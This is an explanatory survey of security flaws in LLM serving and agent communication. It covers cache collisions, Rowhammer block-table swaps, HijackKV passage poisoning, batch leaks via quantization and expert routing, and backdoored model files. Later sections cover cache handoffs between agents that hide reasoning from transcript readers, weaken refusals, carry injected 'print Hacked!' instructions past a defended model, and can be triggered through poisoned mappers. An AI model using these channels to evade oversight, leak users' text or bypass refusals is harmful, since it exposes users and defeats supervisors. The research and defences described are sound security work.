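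Pairs with opposite labels are a deliberately bad case. When the researchers paired an ordinary base model with its developer's instruction-trained version, 18 of 20 prompts retrieved the wrong state, yet accuracy stayed at 94%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, which could be chance. The damage appears when two versions differ on something determined by the cached part of the prompt. For example, if a company had just retrained its model to stop giving a certain answer, old cache entries could bring that answer back for a while after the update.

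The researchers had no commercial traffic data that recorded configurations, so they used constructed workloads to estimate how often such mix-ups happen. 83.5% of requests received the wrong state when every shared opening was already in the store under the wrong configuration, compared with 1.5% when each server had its own entries ready. On four servers that divided requests evenly, the figure was 10%, and it was almost zero when requests with the same opening always went to the same server. A newly started server is most at risk because its own cache is empty.

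These errors don't require an attacker, but the same omission can help one. vLLM lets customers set a cache salt, a value mixed into an entry's lookup key so that only requests with the same value can reuse the entry. The three programs also leave out the salt. In a test, an attacker on another server used response times to pick a victim's prompt out of 100 candidates with 93% accuracy, even though the victim had set a salt.

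SGLang has since added an identifier for the adapter, but builds it from the adapter's name and location. If somebody replaces the weights at the same location, the identifier stays the same and the new adapter receives the old one's state. Song and colleagues instead compute SGLang's identifier from the adapter's contents. Adding the missing information to the cache labels prevented all the wrong matches in their tests and changed the response time by at most 0.34 milliseconds.

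### Making a server look in the wrong place

The faults so far were accidents, but an attacker can also try to cause a wrong match. A prefix cache identifies text by its hash, so reuse is exact only if two different texts never have the same hash. If an attacker can construct two texts that share one, the server will give another user the state the attacker prepared. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that used such collisions to poison caches and get around content moderation, and notes that vLLM has adopted countermeasures. Stronger hash functions are enough to stop this attack, because the attacker has to go through the normal lookup.

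BlockJack bypasses the lookup. vLLM keeps a block table with one row for each active request, listing the numbers of the memory blocks that hold the request's keys and values. If Bob's row reads 3, 7, 12, block 3 holds the keys and values for his first 16 tokens and block 7 holds those for the next 16. In binary, 7 is 111 and 5 is 101, so a single wrong bit turns 7 into 5. The model then reads block 5 for that part of Bob's prompt, even if it belongs to a customer called Mallory. The prompts, the weights and the contents of both blocks are still correct.

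A hardware weakness called Rowhammer can produce such an error. If a program accesses one row of memory very often, bits in physically adjacent rows sometimes flip. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send ordinary requests and can also run software, without special privileges, on the same physical machine as the model. The machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer, and the attacker must know public details such as the service's prompt format. The attacker cannot read or change the server's memory directly.

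This is more access than most customers of a commercial model have, since they can send text to the server but cannot run programs on it. The attack is more realistic where unrelated customers rent parts of the same machine.

What the attacker gains depends on which row the error affects. If the error affects Mallory's row, the model answers her from Bob's prompt. In one test, Bob wrote that he had stage 2 lung cancer and Mallory asked about flu. After the change, the model's reply to Mallory expressed sympathy for her lung cancer and discussed surgery and chemotherapy. One wrong entry was enough to reveal a victim's text on all seven models in the study, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some choices of block failed, producing a refusal, endless repetition or a single word.

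If the error is in Bob's row, his answer draws on Mallory's prompt. In another test, Bob described crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats, while Mallory described mild chest pain that seemed related to food and stress. Bob's normal reply included advice to seek medical help immediately and mentioned a possible heart attack. The altered reply mentioned acid reflux and muscle strain instead, and listed food and stress as possible causes. This reply was still about chest pain, so Bob would have had little reason to suspect anything.

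The researchers repeated this with 248 scenarios based on real messages from patients to an online medical service. They counted how often the altered reply recommended less urgent care than the normal one while still seeming to fit the patient's question. The rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%, depending on which model wrote the replies and which of five language models judged them. No doctors judged the replies.

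These percentages describe what happens after the block table has been changed, not how often an attacker would manage to change it. The researchers overwrote the entry with software for these tests, and separately showed that physical Rowhammer could produce both a leak and an altered answer. An attacker can most easily target a particular victim on a recently started server, because vLLM at first assigns blocks in numerical order. Once every block has been used, the attacker can only guess, and the error may affect another customer or have no useful effect.

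The vLLM team confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026. The maintainer of Sonar, a serving program derived from vLLM, reproduced it in November. Both have proposed patches that check whether a block belongs to the request about to read it.

### Changing the contents of an entry

Even when the server finds the right cache entry, the contents may be harmful, because someone who can write to the server's memory can replace them. In an attack called History Swapping, the attacker overwrites part of an active conversation's cache with a cache computed earlier from a conversation on a different topic. Other attacks add noise to stored keys or flip individual bits in stored values. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of these attacks require access to the system itself.

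Such attacks show that the cache can steer a model as effectively as its prompt. They are weaker evidence about whether one customer can influence another, because an attacker who can overwrite the server's memory may also be able to change the prompts, the replies or even the weights. It is harder for an attacker to get harmful contents into a shared cache using only ordinary requests.

Exact prefix caching cannot change another instance's answers, because the text fully determines the cached entry. But LMCache and similar systems reuse a passage's stored state even when different text comes before it. The current text then no longer fully determines the entry, so reuse isn't guaranteed to leave answers unchanged.

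### How a passage carries the text before it

From the second layer on, a token's keys and values contain information about the text before it. The server computes each layer's keys and values from the token's own vector. When this vector enters the first layer, it represents only the token and, in some models, its position. Attention in the first layer then mixes in the values of earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from the result.

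In the three-token example in the first section, changing the second token's value changed the attention layer's output for the third token from about (3.3, 7.6) to about (10, 0.9). Suppose two texts differ only in this way and, for simplicity, that the next layer's value is the first of the two numbers. The server then stores about 3.3 for the third token in the first text and about 10 in the second, although the third token is identical in both.

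Suppose the server caches the third token's value when processing the second text, then reuses it in a prompt that contains the first. It retrieves 10, where fresh computation would give 3.3, because the cached value still reflects the old text's second token, which is not in the new prompt. In a real model, this happens in dozens of layers and for every token in the passage.

The designers of these systems knew that the stored numbers would be slightly wrong. They treated this as a quality problem and recomputed some tokens, usually 10% to 20% of the reused ones, in their new context. This can restore most of the accuracy for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues asked what happens if somebody chooses the earlier text to make the error's effect as large as possible.

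### Poisoning a passage that others will use

The HijackKV attack targets passages that many people are likely to include in their prompts, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions or a Wikipedia article. The attacker sends a request with specially prepared text followed by the unaltered passage. The server computes and stores the passage's keys and values, which the prepared text has influenced. When another user later sends the same passage, the server reuses the stored keys and values. The model then gives that user an answer the attacker wanted, although the user's prompt contains nothing from the attacker.

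In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model will read, so a filter or a careful reader might find them in the model's input. With HijackKV, however, the victim's prompt contains only a genuine passage. A filter would have to check the attacker's earlier request, which contains the prepared text.

In HijackKV, the attacker sends requests like any other customer, and cannot directly read or edit the cache or influence what the victim types. The attack requires a server that reuses cached passages regardless of what came before them and shares them between users, and the attacker must know that it does both. The attacker also needs a model on which to prepare the text beforehand. This is an identical copy of the server's model in one version of the attack and a different model in the other, which relies on the text having a similar effect on both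 models.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% with a single attempt. The attack also worked when only 10% of the matching chunks came from the cache, and when the server recomputed up to half of the reused tokens. It still worked after more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text, so a conversation could stay affected for several turns.

Recomputing more tokens doesn't fully remove the influence, because the refreshed tokens still attend to the ones the server didn't recompute. In the deeper layers, their new keys and values absorb some of the same influence. The experiment by Song and colleagues with the wrong adapter suggests something similar, since state from the wrong source did nearly all its damage when it made up only a quarter of the prompt. Recomputing every token would remove the influence completely, but the cache would then save no computation.

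The 94% figure does not estimate how often the attack would succeed against a commercial service. The victim has to send the chosen passage while the attacker's version is still in the cache. If another user's request has already stored a clean version, the server may use that one instead. It is also unclear how many services share such passages between strangers. The technique is commercially available in LMCache, but a company may well use it only for its own staff, so the attacker would have to be an insider or have a stolen account.

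The attack also doesn't work on the prefix caches that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Relays that pool their customers' API keys let one customer find out what another has sent, but no customer can use the cache to change another's answer as long as the provider reuses cached states only for prompts whose openings match exactly.

When the attack works, it lasts longer than most other effects on answers. One request can affect everyone who sends the passage until the server discards the cached entry. Restarting the model with an empty cache ends the effect, because the attack doesn't change the weights.

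### Reasoning that is no longer in the transcript

The same mechanism can operate without an attacker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To save space, the software often removes this reasoning before the next turn but keeps the answer. The server first computed the answer's keys and values while the reasoning still preceded it, so they reflect some of that reasoning.

When software removes a model's reasoning from a conversation, an exact prefix cache correctly stops using the old entry for the answer that followed, because the text before the answer has changed. The server then computes a new entry. A system that keeps the old entry because the answer's own words haven't changed also keeps the influence of the removed reasoning. The model's next reply may then depend on something that appears nowhere in the transcript, such as a plan it considered and rejected.

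Within one conversation, a cached entry from an instance affects that instance's own later answers. It affects another instance if the server reuses the entry elsewhere, for example when one agent quotes another's answer and the quotation matches the cached passage. The quoting agent would then receive the other agent's words along with traces of reasoning that the other agent never sent.

The HijackKV results don't show how large the effect is for ordinary reasoning, because the attackers searched specifically for text that would have a strong influence. The effect matters most to people who oversee a model by reading its transcripts, since a transcript would no longer contain everything that shaped the answer. An operator can test for it by running the same transcript twice, once with the reused cache entries and once with an empty cache, and comparing the next-token probabilities. Any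 difference larger than rounding error comes from something that is not in the text.

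## Do requests processed in the same batch affect one another?

Rounding error can let one request affect another when a server computes them together, as servers nearly always do to save time. To produce one token, a graphics processor has to read the model's weights from memory, usually about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. This takes longer than the arithmetic for a single request, so a processor that does the arithmetic for 50 requests each time it reads the weights produces 50 tokens in only slightly more time than one.

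In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) examined ten mainstream serving engines and found that all of them work in steps. In each step, the engine selects a batch of requests, runs it through the model once and releases the results. A request that is already generating text adds one token to the step, while a new prompt may add thousands. Requests can join or leave between steps, so a long reply may be processed alongside many different requests before it is finished.

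Requests that share an engine affect one another's timing. Sun and Xiao found that when 1,024 of one request's tokens were already in the prefix cache, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a cache hit by timing their other requests, even if the provider delays the reply to the request that hit. The text of a reply, however, should not depend on the other requests.

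### Why the rows should be independent

The server stacks the vectors of all the tokens in a step into one matrix, with a row for each token, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Suppose Alice's row is (1, 2), Bob's is (0, 3), and the weights are

W = [1 0; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Alice's output is (1×1 + 2×1, 1×0 + 2×2) = (3, 4), and Bob's is (3, 6). If Bob's row changes to (5, 5), his output changes but Alice's is still (3, 4), because none of his numbers appears in her sums. Attention layers do combine tokens, but only within one conversation. With exact arithmetic, then, noninterference holds between the rows of a batch.

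### Rounding

The rounding that slightly affects reused cache entries also affects batches. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so near 100,000,000 the nearest numbers it can represent are 8 apart, and the order of a sum can matter:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, which loses the 1. Language models mostly use 16-bit numbers, which are even less precise.

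Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. Each number in an output row is a sum of thousands of products, and a graphics processor computes these sums on many cores in parallel. A large batch has enough sums for every core to compute whole ones. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. Alice's numbers are the same either way, but the rounding may differ.

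In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason models give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the server always picks the most probable token. The researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. This was evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that replies vary because a processor's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests also gives the same replies, but Alice can't reproduce hers because she controls only one of the requests.

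In one experiment, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". A rounding difference can change a token only when two candidates are almost equally probable, but once it does, the model generates every later token from a different text.

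These changes don't seem to make answers worse on average. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on SGLang with the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Each model received the problems under three loads: eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

| Model | Problems where the text changed with the load | Problems where the final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
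|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Rounding therefore routinely changes answers on ordinary servers, though it is of little use to an attacker. They could change the size of Alice's batch by sending many requests, but this would at most switch her reply between versions to which the model assigns almost equal probability. The attacker would also have to predict which version each batch size produces, and other customers' requests keep changing the batch.

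Rounding can do more damage in training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates replies and another recomputes the probabilities of their tokens before updating the weights. The method works best if the two programs agree exactly. In one setup with standard software, Xin and colleagues found exact agreement on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step. With a training recipe already known to be fragile, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When both programs used identical arithmetic, the reward reached 0.843. Batching is only one cause of the disagreement, because the two programs normally also use different software for the same calculations.

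### What it costs to remove the differences

Thinking Machines Lab removed the differences by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor. The new kernels add each row's numbers in the same order at every batch size, even if this leaves some cores idle. In attention, they split the keys into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts, so 1,000 keys always make three parts of 256 and one of 232. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output regardless of its position in the batch and the other requests there. Strict isolation between tenants would require this property, among others.

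With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved the attention kernel. SGLang adopted the kernels within weeks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with its two faster attention kernels. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs with standard settings and one in deterministic mode.

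The slowdown can affect customers who don't need identical replies. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, only one of which had to be reproducible. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second.

Batch-invariant kernels are also not enough by themselves. A serving program has several kernels for the same calculation and chooses among them partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and two batch-invariant kernels may round differently. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and cache must give the kernels the same input each time, including the same division of a prompt into cached and new tokens.

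vLLM and SGLang deal with the choice of kernels by using a single cautious one for each operation. On models spread over four graphics processors, Xin and colleagues found that this took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, though the highest figures come from overloaded servers with ever-growing queues. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes in advance the few values through which the batch affects the choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. Its settings have to suit the traffic, however, and in one test the settings for a different kind of traffic made replies 4.17 times slower than the right ones. CoRun takes another approach and pads batches to a fixed size, so that each calculation always has the same shape.

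As of late 2026, operators still have to switch batch invariance on. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the models developers have tested it on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says its deterministic mode is off by default. Both pages recommend the feature mainly for testing, debugging and reinforcement learning, so most customers' replies probably still depend on the batch.

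### One scale for the whole batch

Ordinary rounding depends on the shape of the batch and reveals little about the other requests. Some servers, however, round in a way that depends on what those requests contain. To save time and memory, they convert the numbers inside the model to 8 bits, which allow only 256 different values. The server has to choose how far apart these values are. In dynamic quantization, it does so during the calculation, from the largest and smallest numbers it finds:

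step = (largest − smallest) / 255

If the server computes one rounding step for the entire batch, each user's numbers affect how everyone else's are rounded. Suppose the numbers in a batch run from −1 to 1.55. The step is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and the server can store Mallory's 0.34 exactly. Mallory then sends the same request again, in a batch where Bob's request raises the largest number to 24.5. The step grows to 0.1, and the server rounds her 0.34 to 0.3. Since her request didn't change, she can learn something about Bob's from the difference.

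Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this to recover text in *Quantamination*. The attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's, and at each step the attacker records the probability of the most likely token in their own reply. The attacker then runs the same model, tries one candidate after another in place of the victim's token, and looks for the one that gives the same probability to within about a millionth. As in the cache attacks, a language model suggests likely next tokens to try.

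On three small models, the attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. On two general-purpose models, it took an average of 985 and 1,343 guesses per token for Wikipedia passages. The attack was much slower on text unlike the model's training data. With a model trained on children's stories, only eight of 100 runs on news text finished in time.

The largest of these models had 135 million parameters, and the batch contained only the attacker and the victim. On a commercial service, other rounding differences might hide the signal. When the researchers sent the same short prompt 20 times to one provider at temperature 0, the probabilities varied from run to run.

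Even so, the flaw occurs in untampered software, and an attacker can exploit it against whichever request shares their batch. The researchers found it in vLLM's default setting for one 8-bit format, in an optional setting of SGLang, and in the defaults of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, two general-purpose programs for running neural networks. An attacker might also make a neighbour's answer less accurate with input that produces very large numbers, but the researchers tested only the leak. Computing a separate step for each token removes the influence. Many language model servers already do this, and it can be faster.

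### When experts run out of room

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small component called a router scores each token for each expert, and only the best-matching experts process that token. This allows a model to have many weights without using all of them for every token. It also means that many tokens may need the same expert at once. Some designs therefore limit each expert's capacity:

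C = (N / E) × c

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, E the number of experts and c a factor that the operator sets.

Suppose there are two experts, c is 1, and Mallory and Bob each send four tokens, each of which needs one expert. Each expert has room for 8 / 2 × 1 = 4 tokens. Two of Bob's tokens match the first expert and two match the second. If Mallory's tokens are split the same way, all eight fit. But if all four of hers match the first expert and come earlier in the batch, they fill it, and Bob's two tokens that match it skip that layer. If one of those tokens enters the layer with the value 5 and the expert would have added 3, the next layer receives 5 instead of 8. Bob's answer may change although his prompt is the same.

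*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy experiment that an attacker can use such displacement to change another user's output. The experiment used Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, but had to add a capacity limit. The normal version of Mixtral has no such limit and is not vulnerable to this attack.

Later that year, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues used the same kind of competition to steal text (*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, 2024). They replaced Mixtral's router with expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. The attacker fills an expert until one place remains, then sends a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens have the same score, and their order in the batch determines which one gets the place. The attacker then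 repeats the request with the order reversed. If the expert processes the guessed token only when it comes first, the guess was correct.

The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter, using about 100 requests per letter. The attacker had a full copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside their own. The experiment used only the first two layers of the model, and the researchers rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. They considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the time.

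Mixture-of-experts language models now commonly run without a limit on how many tokens each expert can process. If too many tokens need one expert, the batch takes longer, but every token still reaches its expert. Batch-invariance tests support this for several open models. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave identical probabilities regardless of which requests shared its batch, once the kernels were made batch-invariant. vLLM's developers report batch invariance for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, two other mixture-of-experts models. Consistent rounding could hardly have made the outputs identical if requests were displacing one another's tokens. Companies seldom publish how their closed models route tokens, so outsiders can't rule out displacement in those models.

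*Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some image-recognition models still drop tokens when an expert is full. In such a model, an attacker who can share a batch with another user might displace that user's tokens.

### Models built to mix requests

Someone who can alter the model file can deliberately make requests in a batch affect one another, without relying on accidents of rounding or routing. Besides the model's weights, the file can contain an ordered list of the operations the computer should perform. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in this list. They added a few operations that check for a trigger at the start of a prompt and copy data from one row of the batch to another if they find it.

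One trigger sends the attacker the reply meant for another user, and a second sends that user the attacker's reply. Both work every time because the model copies the data directly. Neither reveals the victim's prompt, so the researchers also built a version that changes the numbers inside the model to steer the victim's reply, for example by making the model repeat the prompt before answering. In tests on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this worked for 88% to 100% of prompts when the best layer was used. The same method could make each model refuse every request.

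This is by far the strongest effect that one request in a batch has had on another, and the attacker chooses what the effect is. But the attack requires a tampered model, and the attacker can't choose who shares the batch. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger is models that third parties convert to another format or modify and then offer for download.

They also wrote a program that checks a model before anyone uses it. It numbers the users in a batch, follows their data through every operation, and records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced each value. If a value depends only on user 2, the record is (2, 2). If the model adds something from user 5, the record becomes (2, 5), which shows that the data has mixed. If every output depends only on its own user, the program has proved noninterference between the rows, although the proof doesn't cover timing.

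The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269. These leaks came from dynamic quantization with one scale for the whole batch and seem to be unintentional. The check was inconclusive for the rest, in some cases because it didn't support all of their operations.

Each proof covers only one input size, and a backdoor could be active only at other sizes. Zou and colleagues built an image-recognition model whose backdoor depends on batch size. One layer responds to a trigger in the image, and experts in a later layer cancel the response. In large batches, these experts have too little capacity, so some tokens skip them and the backdoor takes effect. The trigger succeeded in 76% to 87% of cases in large batches and in fewer than 9% in small ones. Four standard backdoor detection methods missed it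 because they examine images one at a time or in small batches.

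## What changes when models exchange internal states on purpose?

One instance's keys and values can reach another through a bug, an attack or an imprecise cache. Some researchers also build systems in which agents share them deliberately, which they call latent communication. The main goal is to save time. An agent that reports in text has to write its findings token by token, and the receiving agent has to process every token again. Text also leaves out most of what the first agent computed.

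### How one agent reads another's state

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced a system called LatentMAS, in which copies of one model take different roles, such as planner, critic and refiner. *SkillMem* (2026), which builds on it, sets out the steps. Instead of turning the output of its last layer into a token, a LatentMAS agent feeds it back in directly. If h is the vector that leaves the last layer, the next input is

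z = φ(h)

where φ converts an output vector into the form that the first layer expects. The agent takes several such steps without writing a word, and each one adds keys and values to its KV cache. It then passes the whole cache to the next agent, which adds its own instructions and steps. Only the last agent writes an answer.

This needs no training because the agents are copies of the same model. They compute queries, keys and values with the same matrices, so the critic's queries match the planner's keys just as they would match its own. The critic therefore processes the planner's state as an earlier part of its own computation.

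Two different models usually can't use each other's caches directly. Suppose one model marks names in the first entry of its keys and another marks them in the second. The second model detects names with the query (0, 3). Its own key for "Alice" is (0, 1), which gives a score of 3. The first model's key for "Alice" is (1, 0), which gives a score of 0, so the second model would miss the name. Swapping the two entries would fix this example, but real models differ in thousands of such ways. They also often differ in their number of layers and in how they split text into tokens. Developers therefore train a mapper to translate one model's cache into the other's format.

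Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small neural network for this. Both models read the same question. In each layer, the network combines their caches and adds the result to the receiving model's own:

new cache = own cache + F(own cache, other model's cache)

The receiving model therefore keeps its own representation of the question and adds some information from the other model's. A switch in each layer can turn the addition off where it doesn't help. Training updates only the network F and these switches, not the two language models.

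An experiment with a single model shows why this can help. The researchers gave it worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' cache entries before it answered. Its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 63.4% when it kept the examples and 58.4% when it never saw them. Most of the benefit remained because the question's own keys and values already contained information from the examples. HijackKV's poisoned passages exploit the same effect.

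### What the systems gain over text

Fu and colleagues report that models exchanging caches had an average accuracy 3.1% to 5.4% higher than models communicating in text, and answered 2.5 times as fast. With one pair of very small models, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 to write an 80-token message. The cache version took 445 milliseconds.

LatentMAS also improved accuracy and speed over text, according to its developers. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found that a chain of four agents ran 4.1 times as fast with LatentMAS as with text.

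Latent communication could be especially useful when each agent has information the others don't. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) divided the evidence for each question among several specialist agents that reported to a coordinator. All were copies of Qwen3-4B. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly with the specialists' caches and 15 with short text statements. This difference could be due to chance, but a larger model showed a similar difference that probably wasn't. On a second set of 7,405 questions, Qwen3-4B got 45.0% right with caches and 24.4% with text.

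The comparison somewhat favours caches, because a specialist's cache covers all the evidence it read, while its statement is only a brief summary. A longer statement might have narrowed the gap. The caches also took up about 279 megabytes per question in the 65-question test, whereas a short statement needs perhaps a few hundred bytes.

### What a reader no longer sees

When agents communicate in text, a supervisor can read every message. In LatentMAS, the supervisor has nothing to read until the last agent answers. Brito and Baquero had each specialist send a short, readable statement along with its cache, and a verifier could reject specialists whose statements looked wrong. But the statement and the cache are separate, so a specialist can send a sensible statement with an unrelated cache.

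To test this, the researchers corrupted one specialist per question. Most of the attacks changed only the cache entries from that specialist's silent reasoning steps. The table shows how many of the 65 questions the coordinator then answered correctly, with and without two possible defences. In the first, the verifier checked the statements. The second rejected any specialist whose keys were more than 1.25 times the typical size of the others' keys.

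| What the corrupted specialist sent | No defence | Statements checked | Key sizes checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal state (no attack) | 21 | – | – |
| A state computed while arguing for a wrong answer | 15 | 13 | – |
| Random numbers for its reasoning steps | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Its reasoning steps multiplied by 8 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Its reasoning steps with plus and minus reversed | 23 | – | – |
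| Changes optimized to cause errors at normal size | 5 | – | 5 |

A single specialist could ruin every answer while its visible statement looked normal. Comparable attacks through text did not make the text version perform worse. Checking statements helped only partly and also rejected many honest specialists.

Checking key sizes caught both crude attacks every time but never caught the optimized one. The optimized attack requires the coordinator's weights and a separate calculation for each question. Reusing changes optimized for other questions did much less damage, and that damage could have been chance. Random changes of normal size did no harm, so the crude attacks apparently worked because their numbers were abnormally large.

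The attack in which the attacker argued for a wrong answer is closer to ordinary lying. The coordinator chose that answer on 27 of the 65 questions, although the overall drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

### When the mapper changes what a model refuses

Passing a cache between different models can change behaviour even if no one involved acts maliciously. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families with four kinds of mapper, each trained on two collections of text, for a total of 24 settings. In each setting, a smaller model read the request, the mapper translated its cache, and a larger model answered. The baseline was the larger model reading the same request itself.

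The first test used 240 plainly harmful requests that made no attempt to trick the models. The larger model complied significantly more often in 13 of the 24 settings. In the worst case, its compliance rate rose from 25% to about 50%. Four of the eight Llama mappers lowered the rate, one of them from 30% to 14%, but only two of these reductions held up when the model picked its tokens partly at random.

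A model's decision to refuse depends on how it represents the request internally. Developers train mappers to reproduce the larger model's cache on ordinary text, and a mapper can do this well while still distorting the features that lead to a refusal. In seven settings, the combination complied significantly more often than the smaller model did on its own, so the smaller model's weaker refusals don't fully explain the compliance.

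Attackers can make this much worse. When the researchers replaced the smaller model with a public version altered to stop refusing, the larger model complied more often in all 24 settings, by 16 to 45 percentage points. It still did well on general knowledge tests, so routine capability checks would not have revealed the problem. An attacker with all the weights can also search for a string of characters that makes the larger model comply. Searching through one Llama mapper worked for 92.5% of requests, compared with 37.5% when the same kind of search targeted the larger model directly.

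### A defence that the handoff bypasses

Meta-SecAlign-8B is a Llama model further trained to resist prompt injection, so it should ignore instructions hidden in what it reads. Baser and colleagues planted the command to print "Hacked!" in documents and counted how often the model obeyed. It obeyed 0.4% of the time when it read the documents itself. When a 3-billion-parameter assistant read them and passed on its cache, the rate reached 44.2% with one mapper and 26% to 30% with the four mappers trained on the standard text collection.

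Translation errors can't be the main cause. Meta-SecAlign can read the caches of the Llama model it was trained from without a mapper, with almost no loss of accuracy on general tests. When that undefended model read the documents, Meta-SecAlign still followed injected instructions 31.9% of the time, nearly as often as the undefended model on its own (34.7%). The extra training had mostly changed how Meta-SecAlign reads untrusted text, so it offers little protection when another model reads that text.

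The same problem could affect any system in which a well-protected main agent leaves web browsing to a cheaper assistant. If the assistant reports back in text, the main agent at least reads the report itself.

A mapper also has its own weights, so changes to it outlast any single handoff. The researchers poisoned a Qwen mapper's training data so that a trigger in the prompt would suppress refusals. With the trigger, the larger model complied with up to 49.2% of harmful requests, compared with 20.8% through a clean mapper. Without the trigger, the model complied less often through the poisoned mapper than through the clean one, so the poisoned mapper might well have scored better on a safety test.

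### Proving who sent a state

A system can at least check that a cache arrives as it was sent. Brito and Baquero used a message authentication code, a short code that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to repeat the calculation and compares the results. Changing one number in the cache changes the code. The code also covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model and the visible statement, so an attacker can't pass off one specialist's cache as another's.

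The check accepted all 774 unaltered handoffs and rejected all 295 altered ones. Most of these handoffs were reconstructed from stored records because the original experiments had not saved the full caches, but separate tests on real cache data gave the same result. When the coordinator dropped the specialist whose cache had failed the check, it answered 22 of 65 questions correctly, as many as without an attack.

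However, authentication proves only who sent a state and that it arrived unaltered. A corrupted specialist with a valid key can sign a harmful cache, and the check will accept it. The assistant that reads a web page with hidden instructions is uncorrupted, and its cache arrives unaltered with a valid signature, but the main agent still follows those instructions. A mapper adds another party to trust, since the translated cache no longer matches the original signature.

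### A watermark that survives tampering

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) tried to put the proof in the cache itself. The sender slightly raises or lowers 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, following a pattern set by a secret key. A checker with the same secret key measures how closely the cache follows the pattern. This watermark is supposed to be fragile, meaning that any change to the cache large enough to affect the next agent would also disrupt the pattern.

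It did not noticeably affect accuracy, and the checker detected it in all 1,500 untouched handoffs. Those handoffs scored 0.307 on average and never below 0.291, while checking with the wrong key gave scores of at most 0.007. The researchers therefore accepted any cache that scored above 0.01.

By that rule, every tampered cache in their tests would also pass. One attack reduced the agents' accuracy on mathematics problems from 92.4% to zero, but the average score fell only to 0.291. Another reduced accuracy to 1.4% and left the score at 0.302. Beheshti and Xu report a 100% detection rate for such attacks, but this means that the checker still found the watermark, not that it detected the tampering. A higher threshold would catch the crudest attacks, but 0.302 is well within the range of scores for untampered caches.

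The watermark works better against replacement. When the pattern also depended on the question, attackers who reused an old cache for a new question failed in 499 of 500 attempts. The checker can also detect when an agent in the middle of a chain discards its input and makes something up, because the earlier agents' watermarks are then missing. But an agent that keeps its input and adds harmful content under its own valid watermark would still pass. The method also requires all agents to have the same architecture, and compressing the cache can cause false alarms.

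### Correcting a state before the model reads it

Baser and colleagues tried to correct the content instead of verifying the sender. Their HandoffGuard adjusts each translated cache so that the receiving model answers as if it had read the request itself. Against the altered models used in its training, HandoffGuard brought compliance with harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the normal rate, or below it, with little loss of accuracy.

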